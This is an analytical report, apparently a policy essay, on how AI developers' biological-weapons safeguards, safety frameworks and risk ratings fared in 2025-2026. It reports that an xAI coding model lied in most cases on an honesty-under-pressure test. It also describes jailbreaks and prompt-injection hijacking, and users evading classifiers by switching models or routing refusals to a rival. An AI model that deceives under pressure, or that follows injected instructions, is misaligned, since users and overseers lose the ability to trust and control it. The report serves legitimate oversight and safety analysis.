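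By August, xAI was using AI-based filters on all its products. It had worked with SecureBio, RAND and others to identify five steps at which to withhold detailed help: planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining the materials, understanding what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and carrying out the laboratory methods. It also trained Grok to refuse harmful requests and included its refusal policy in the instructions given to the model before each conversation. Grok 4 answered almost none of thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and about 1% or fewer when xAI added a jailbreak. But these requests covered crime in general, and according to the comparison of four developers, xAI had not explained what its biological filters were or how well they worked.

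The finished framework appeared on the same day as the model card. It said xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. Unusually, xAI measured how often the protected model gave dangerous answers instead of tying its protections to a capability threshold. This has the advantage that a company cannot avoid the filters by arguing that its model is too weak to need them. But the limit is lenient, and the rule does not require the questions to include jailbreaks. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asked a question in 14 different ways would have better than even odds of getting an answer. Repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason, so the true odds are probably lower, but xAI did not publish a test of this.

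xAI also claimed that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It offered no evidence. A week later Elon Musk, its chief executive, alleged that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that this should have been impossible if the claim were true, since a motivated outsider can recruit or hack an insider. Code is not the same as model weights, and xAI might guard the weights better, but Musk's account makes the claim hard to take on trust. The critique also noted that the draft had set thresholds for test results which the final version dropped.

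xAI soon broke the other numerical rule in its framework, according to Gallagher. The company had promised not to deploy a model that lied in half or more of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Eight days after adopting the rule, it released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of them, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model meant for coding.

The biological filters lasted longer. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes them again in November, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports in April that the input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The April card gives a much worse result for a protection that mainly serves users. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading hijacked it 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. The two tests may have used different set-ups, but the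 direction is the opposite of what the externality argument predicts.

In July 2026 xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5. It called the model's hazardous biological knowledge "sub-threshold" without stating the threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, between the two scores that had made biology the area of highest concern a year earlier, though the newer test may have included images, so the scores are not strictly comparable. With its safeguards on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests, well within the one-in-20 rule. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) also advertises "non-intrusive safeguards" and promises not to restrict any legitimate use. xAI kept its biological filters while trying to attract customers who were tired of other companies' refusals. Losing such customers is what the lost-sales term *s* measures in the keep-or-drop condition.

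### Why filters cannot bind a downloaded model

All the filters described so far run on the developer's servers. This lets the developer notice a pattern over several weeks, close an account, or fix a filter for all users at once after someone finds a jailbreak.

People who download an open-weight model escape all of this, as would someone who stole the weights. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because copies will still circulate after it deletes the original.

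A developer of open-weight models therefore has to do its safety work before release. It can leave hazardous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. It can also retrain the model as an attacker would and measure how dangerous it becomes. If it becomes too dangerous, the only dependable safeguard left is to keep the weights private.

### Meta's framework and Llama 4

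Meta, the best-known American developer of open-weight models, published its framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The framework covered biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. Meta listed the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as low-skilled people obtaining known biological weapons, and then assessed how much a model would contribute to them. It would not release a model that would significantly help someone cause such a catastrophe unless it could reduce the risk to a moderate level. If a model would "uniquely enable" one and Meta could not prevent this, the company would stop developing it.

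Because of the word "uniquely", this standard depends on what else is available when the developer applies it, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's baselines are fixed. It is therefore likely to become easier to meet as other companies release more capable models. This could have much the same effect as a competitor clause, though the standard isn't written as one.

Two months later Meta released Llama 4 with open weights. Meta said it had used expert-designed tests to check whether the model could help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it published no scores. Kahn and Nolan found the model card about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers criticised both. Meta also offered Llama Guard, a separate classifier that businesses could run alongside the model. It may help a business protect its own service, but an attacker will not install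 it.

Llama 4 was probably less dangerous than the strongest closed models of 2025, so Meta may have been right to release it. But readers had to take this on trust, and mistakes are hardest to correct after an open release. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be careful about which models it made open. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Meta had risen from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking of AI companies' safety practices, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

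### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published more evidence when it released its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had postponed the release in July to allow more time for safety tests, saying the company could not take the weights back afterwards. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous CBRN material out of the training data.

OpenAI's main test simulated a well-resourced attacker. Its researchers took the larger model, gave it a web browser, and trained it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats and to stop refusing requests. They then ran the retrained model through OpenAI's biological tests.

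1. **Did it reach High capability?** OpenAI concluded that it did not. The retrained model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.
2. **Did it add much to what attackers could already download?** OpenAI found that it might increase the biological ability of open models slightly, but that other open-weight models, including Chinese ones, already came close on most of the tests.

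This was a much better test than measuring the model as released, because it removed the protections an attacker would remove. Few terrorist groups could match OpenAI's skill at training models, so the test probably overstated what an attacker could do in 2025. It may understate what one could do later, because the weights will remain available as training methods and tools improve.

The comparison with o3 is the weakest part of OpenAI's argument, because o3's rating was doubtful. If o3 should have been rated above the threshold, falling short of o3 was less reassuring than OpenAI suggested. The comparison with other open models can also miss a cumulative increase in danger if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

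### Chinese open models

By mid-2025 most of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. These companies' published biological safeguards were much thinner than those of the leading American developers. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. Zhipu was not among the twelve, although the UK government had listed it as one of the companies that promised to publish a framework.

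The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades, but cautioned that the index rewards self-regulation and openness, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already had binding rules on AI when the United States and Britain did not. These differences explain the companies' missing documentation better than their missing protections. A Chinese regulator can require DeepSeek to filter its own chatbot, but that rule does not bind someone abroad who has downloaded the weights.

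In a safety assessment of R1 that accompanied a September 2025 article in *Nature*, eight months after the model's release, DeepSeek warned that further training could weaken the protections in the public weights. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, and higher when combined with the risk controls on DeepSeek's service. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said early in 2025 that R1 did worse than any other model on his company's test for bioweapons information, though he did not yet consider it dangerous. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Those requests were not specifically about biology, and the center had an interest in the comparison, but the difference is too large for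 small choices in the test to explain.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of leading Chinese and American models. It could not rule out that most of them had reached its "yellow zone" for biology and chemistry, where it recommends stronger protections. A similar conclusion led Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to add filters, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce a filter when other people run the model themselves.

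The gap in capability had narrowed further by July 2026. In a comparison by xAI, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 solved 62.1% of difficult software problems, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. American models had tended to improve at software and virology together, though the two skills are different. That month the Future of Life Institute again gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with xAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Axios.

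### The record by developer

| Developer and model | Biological threshold status declared | Protections at launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | ASL-3 threshold not ruled out | Real-time classifiers, monitoring, new security controls | Launch day |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (17 July 2025) | High, as a precaution | Two filters on all traffic, account bans, little detail on security | Launch day |
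| OpenAI, gpt-oss (5 August 2025) | Below High, even after hostile retraining | Filtered training data and refusal training; no enforceable filters | Launch day |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) | Critical level not reached | No special biological protections announced | Short card on 16 April, details on 28 April |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August 2025) | Alert threshold reached, critical level not ruled out | Filtering, request limits, monitoring, account bans | Launch day |
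| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert threshold not reached, under a new definition | CBRN protections kept as a precaution | November 2025 |
| xAI, Grok 4 (9 July 2025) | None at launch; "low risk" with safeguards in August | Outsider noted first keyword filters on 15 July | 20 August |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | "Sub-threshold", with no threshold stated | Refusal training, biological and chemical filters | 14 July 2026 |
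| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | None published for biology | Refusal training, optional classifier | Short card at launch, no biological scores |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | None | Refusal training; risk controls only on its own service | September 2025 |

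## How dangerous were the models, and did the protections hold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold. Evidence published since then suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with written work but only modestly in the laboratory. The best protections became much harder to defeat over the same period, but in July 2026 outside testers could still defeat those on some leading models with few resources.

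### Why written tests stopped helping

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. In the original study, virologists averaged 22.1% when they could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that o3 beat 94% of the virologists even in their own specialities.

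A high score on this test is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how high a model must score before it could make a novice dangerous. Virologists who score only 22% can still do virology, so the test must leave out much of their ability. Once models had outscored the experts, higher scores did little to help developers decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Other tests gave similar results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first outscored biologists with PhDs on the institute's open-ended questions in 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the biologists, and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting questions.

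Written tests don't measure manual skill or the judgement that people acquire through practice, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. They also don't show how well a novice could use a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong.

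Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices directly, though still only on written and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. The study was small, and only ten people did the shorter written tests.

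The UK institute found something similar when it asked non-experts to write a virology protocol. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. If 20% had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 54% succeeded with AI.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether help from AI models carries over to laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched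 off.

The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The graders did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
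|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by outside experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did worse on the main measure by one person. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and its members grew cells about six days sooner. It also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

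So few people finished that the main result is only weak evidence that there was no effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate is more useful because it makes a very large effect unlikely. In Anthropic's acquisition trial, by comparison, Claude Opus 4 had raised the scores of people's written plans about 2.5-fold.

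The trial could overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one project. But participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A more practised user might have got more help. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that novices needed to watch someone do the work.

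Other laboratory evidence is thinner. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the cell-growing task. Where there is a link, it may only mean that more motivated people both ask more questions and try harder.

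Some experts are more worried than these trials would suggest. In a 2025 report quoted by Futurism, RAND said that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development" by guiding people without training. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as meaningful, and the frameworks do not specify whether a 1.4-fold improvement in a novice's small chance of success would be enough.

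OpenAI's decision to rate o3 below High looks less dangerous after the laboratory trial than it did in 2025, since o3 was one of the models participants used. But OpenAI did not have this evidence when it made the decision, so the trial does not make its reasoning any better.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic said biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, though the results were not enough to show convincingly that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models come out before such trials are finished. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 before the results appeared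 the following February.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case. The same uncertainty makes the companies' promises hard to judge. A developer that reports its model is below the threshold may be right, or it may have demanded more proof of danger than its rivals did.

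By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). It could not give the same assurance about its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a much wider range of biological research questions. That judgment about the older models does not settle whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3, because the ASL-3 threshold concerned people with basic technical training, not sophisticated users.

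OpenAI's risk ratings are harder to follow. It rated its GPT-5.6 models High in 2026, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. But The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public documents, which show that it applied the GPT-5 safeguards to a new coding agent that November. The *Journal* may have been describing an internal rating.

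### How hard the protections were to defeat

The UK AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of leading models with their developers' cooperation and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But breaking the safeguards has become more work. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get biological answers from one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. Another leading system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

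Seven hours is less than a working day, so the second system would not stop a determined expert. The institute expects novices, the attackers the companies had in mind, to need far longer. But an expert might publish a jailbreak, which novices could then use without having to find one themselves. How quickly developers detect and fix jailbreaks therefore matters about as much as how long attackers take to find them.

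Companies protected biology better than most other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports the institute's finding that safeguards against harmful biological requests took about five hours to break, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that smarter models were not noticeably harder to break, and concluded that the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer put into them.

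Differences in effort were clear by July 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. It automatically combined known attack methods and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

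| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested |

xAI had reported that Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests. FAR.AI's result shows how little such a figure can mean when an attacker is free to keep trying new approaches. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belonged to a known type with a known defence, which other developers were already using. Google and xAI could therefore have closed these gaps without new research.

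Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks that still worked on their competitors, but that does not prove that nobody can break them. FAR.AI did not try every kind of attack and mostly recombined old ones, whereas the UK institute's experts invented new ones. On some models, an expert's help increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold.

An attacker can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI protect third parties fully only if Google and xAI have them too and open-weight models are less capable. The UK institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that applies to biology, an open model comparable to Claude Opus 4 would have appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. The institute therefore argues that safeguards give governments and scientists time to prepare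 defences.

### Dangerous answers outside the laboratories

Journalists and scientists kept obtaining answers that the safeguards should have blocked. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) reported that four advanced OpenAI models, two of them available in ChatGPT, gave hundreds of such answers in tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the novices reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. That result mainly reflects the period before the new classifiers, since only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4. The questions were also about dual-use biology rather than openly about weapons.

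In 2026, Cisco, a networking and security company, tested 15 models from five developers. The Next Web reports that Cisco's attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. This wide range is consistent with the differences between developers that FAR.AI and the UK institute found.

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a *New York Times* story, described scientists who had received dangerous answers from chatbots. Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy replied that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act, according to Futurism. OpenAI said that this kind of expert testing does not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. The laboratory trial partly supports both companies. An expert who gets a dangerous answer can tell whether it is right and fill in what is missing, which a novice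 often can't. But the companies had built their filters to block such answers, so each one that got through was a failure of the filter, whether or not a novice could have used it.

The most troubling reports involve real users. According to The Next Web, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025, and experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. The Decoder adds that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. Neither account specifies which model gave the answers or separates biological weapons from ordinary poisons. The model matters because OpenAI's list of models covered by its two biological filters did not include the fast version of GPT-5 that handled most questions.

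OpenAI banned the accounts, but a ban does not undo the answers users have already received. The evidence on whether companies fixed weaknesses in their safeguards is otherwise incomplete. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that outside testers found before it launched ChatGPT agent. In the *New York Times* story, one scientist said that a company he had advised made a few changes to its chatbot, but that they were not enough.

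### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on using Claude in certain countries. Anthropic did not name the scientists or countries, and it did not claim that anyone intended harm.

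| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, at a military institute | The classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit the group's research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The classifier blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones for several weeks |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
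| Cataloguing and redesigning animal venoms, mainly for medicines | Largely unblocked |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely unblocked; the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in reports |

In the first two cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to. In the bird flu case, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic estimated that the models provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The stronger safeguards had limited the help, but the researcher could still exchange thousands of messages with Claude.

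The first case also shows how a rival's weaker safeguards can undermine an AI developer's own. The scientists were customers of an online platform that gave researchers covert access to American models. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the other companies affected, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the case.

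The classifiers allowed most of the work in the other three cases because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons. These users were professional scientists studying questions that also matter for medicine. Anthropic concluded that no filter could reliably distinguish good purposes from bad ones in such work, and that the safest course was to offer the most advanced biological help only to vetted users.

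The cases show that scientists at institutions Anthropic considers worrying want American models enough to evade its controls, and that its staff can sometimes detect these users. Anthropic did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. In a separate search covering 30 days, it found about 35 research projects linked to the institutions of hostile states. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

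These five cases don't show how many others Anthropic missed. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and all five users had disguised their locations, which gave investigators something to look for besides the biology. A lone attacker with an ordinary account in a permitted country would not give them that clue. Such an attacker is also closer to the novice the companies had in mind when they wrote their thresholds, and none of the five cases involved a novice.

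A company can estimate what its monitoring misses by planting cases of its own. OpenAI did this on a small scale before launching ChatGPT agent, when it checked whether its monitoring caught its own testers. It knew how many testers there were, so it could calculate a detection rate. That rate may not hold for someone trying to look like a student, but Anthropic's five cases can't be used to calculate one.

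## Did the developers loosen their own rules?

A developer can weaken a promise without breaking it, by adding an exception or by changing the text before the promise requires it to act. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had an exception that depended on what other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and dropped its promise to stop, alone if necessary, when its protections were not good enough.

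### Exceptions for a careless rival

OpenAI announced its competitor clause in April 2025, in the same revision that removed persuasion from its framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

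Anthropic's policy has included a clause allowing it to loosen its own restrictions since 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI. The clause originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

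Google DeepMind's clause let it relax its recommended security levels if similar models were already widely available and had caused no demonstrable severe harm. This treats a rival's release as evidence of safety, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could relax their rules on the grounds that a rival had made the world more dangerous. A lack of harm so far is weak evidence of safety from biological weapons, since an attack may take years to prepare.

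### The marginal-risk argument

These clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would happen without it. If a rival's unprotected model is available, an attacker can use it instead, so a developer's own protections prevent less harm.

Suppose each attacker tries two equally capable chatbots. If both have good filters, one attacker in ten gets the help they need. If either has no filters, every attacker does. A developer whose rival has no filters therefore prevents nothing by keeping its own, and may lose customers over them. But if the rival has filters, the developer's own stop nine attackers in ten. So two companies with filters have good reason to keep them, but if neither has filters, there is little reason for either to add them first. A competitor clause makes it easier to go from both companies having filters to neither having them.

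The example also exaggerates how readily attackers try other chatbots. Some will ask only the one they already use, and its filter still protects third parties from them, whatever rival developers do.

GovAI has objected to this kind of reasoning because rivals are hard to assess, risks can add up, and standards can ratchet down. Assessing rivals is a serious problem even for well-informed companies. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has written that it is very hard to know how good competitors' protections are, or even how capable their unreleased models are. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreak of Grok 4.5 showed that published refusal rates may not help much.

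Small increases in risk add up across releases. If each new model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the one before, ten releases make it about 2.6 times as likely, though every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. The clauses also create a ratchet, because a developer that lowers its safeguards to match a careless rival becomes another careless rival for the next developer to cite.

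No developer is publicly known to have invoked such a clause to weaken a biological safeguard. OpenAI arguably could have used its clause after xAI released Grok 4, but it launched ChatGPT agent with new filters. OpenAI's silence is fairly good evidence that it did not use the clause, because the clause's conditions required it to announce any use.

Marginal-risk reasoning did influence decisions, but less formally. For example, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, though it did not need an exception because it had rated the model below High.

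### What Anthropic dropped, and what it kept

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without protections that kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops this promise. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

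| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not good enough | Pause training or hold back the model | No general promise to pause |
| Help for novices with known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections | "Maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections |
| Help for expert teams with new weapons | Stronger ASL-4 standards, never clearly defined | Protections as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
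| Theft of weights by governments | Part of the future ASL-4 standard | A recommendation to the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Public reporting | System cards and safeguards reports | Also regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The biological safeguards that Anthropic had activated for Claude Opus 4 stayed in place. Anthropic promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, to continue its bug bounties and jailbreak monitoring, and to have access controls for exempt users. It reserved the right to change the details as long as the protections did not get weaker. But Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments. The 2025 policy would have required it to withdraw the model or delete the weights if interim measures could not cover the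 failure.

Anthropic also asks other companies for weaker protection against theft than it had required of itself. For models that could help novices, it recommends "precautions against opportunistic theft". Its own ASL-3 standard had covered theft by organised criminals and corporate spies, even after the May 2025 amendment on insiders.

The replacements mostly concern disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also sets dated goals in the Roadmap and publicly grades its progress on them, but does not treat them as "hard commitments". Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

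Anthropic dropped its 2024 competitor clause but made marginal risk part of its normal procedure. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger other companies create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its rivals and describe what the company has done to seek regulation. These requirements guard against misuse of the argument better than the 2024 clause did.

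Anthropic retained two promises to delay development or deployment, one if it has a clear lead over every competitor and the other if all its leading competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise is likely to help with biology, because both cover only "highly capable" models, and for now Anthropic judges that by whether a model could double the pace of AI progress. A model could fall short of that test and still make it much easier to develop a new pathogen.

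Williams and Freund describe the overall change as a reversal. Anthropic's old policy started with strong future protections, which the company might lower if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so a company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

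In the post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic added that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the future protections alone. RAND considers its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had no such difficulty with ASL-3, which it had introduced alone and "at reasonable costs". It could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

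Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025, gives a more candid account of how the old rules affected the company. Anthropic's leaders thought a model might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to secure the weights against governments by then without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. He therefore thought that declaring a threshold crossed would be extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the protections were on track, though he did not think the company had actually made unreasonable judgements.

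Under any framework that lets a developer grade its own models, the people who run the tests have a reason to find that a model is below a threshold if crossing it has expensive consequences. The same incentive could explain why OpenAI rated o3 below High in April 2025 and treated similar models as High once its filters were ready, though nobody from OpenAI has given a comparable account.

Anthropic responded by removing the consequence, but it could instead have given the decision to someone with less to lose. Version 3.0 moves towards outside review of the Risk Reports, but requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits significant information. Anthropic was already running pilots of outside review, but Karnofsky defended the late requirement by saying that such review was still experimental and that suitable reviewers might not be available.

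Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company did not feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that this was a U-turn. His remark about competitors is the most direct evidence so far for the view that competition erodes protections for third parties, because an executive gave competition as a reason. When Anthropic narrowed its insider rule in 2025, outsiders could only guess whether competition had played a part.

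The evidence supports a limited version of that view. Anthropic gave up a promise that might have delayed its development by years, but kept protections it had already built and found practical. Karnofsky calls the revision mainly a correction of design flaws and rejects the idea that rivals or politics forced a sudden change. He thinks Anthropic should never have given the impression that it would pause alone.

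### The people who had relied on the promise

Many readers had understood the promise as firm. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic explicitly committed to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic at the time that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

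In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected these exchanges in April 2026 and concluded that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on. He preferred an open retreat to a silent one and did not want the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. But he thought a company should face consequences for going back on its word even when it has good reasons, and he proposed treating the new commitments as statements of intention.

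Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, held a similar view. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, including when he doubted that the company could ever protect its model weights from governments. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

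Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that much of the first policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He said this showed poor judgement, including his own. He thought the policy had played some role in recruitment but doubted that it had made regulation less likely.

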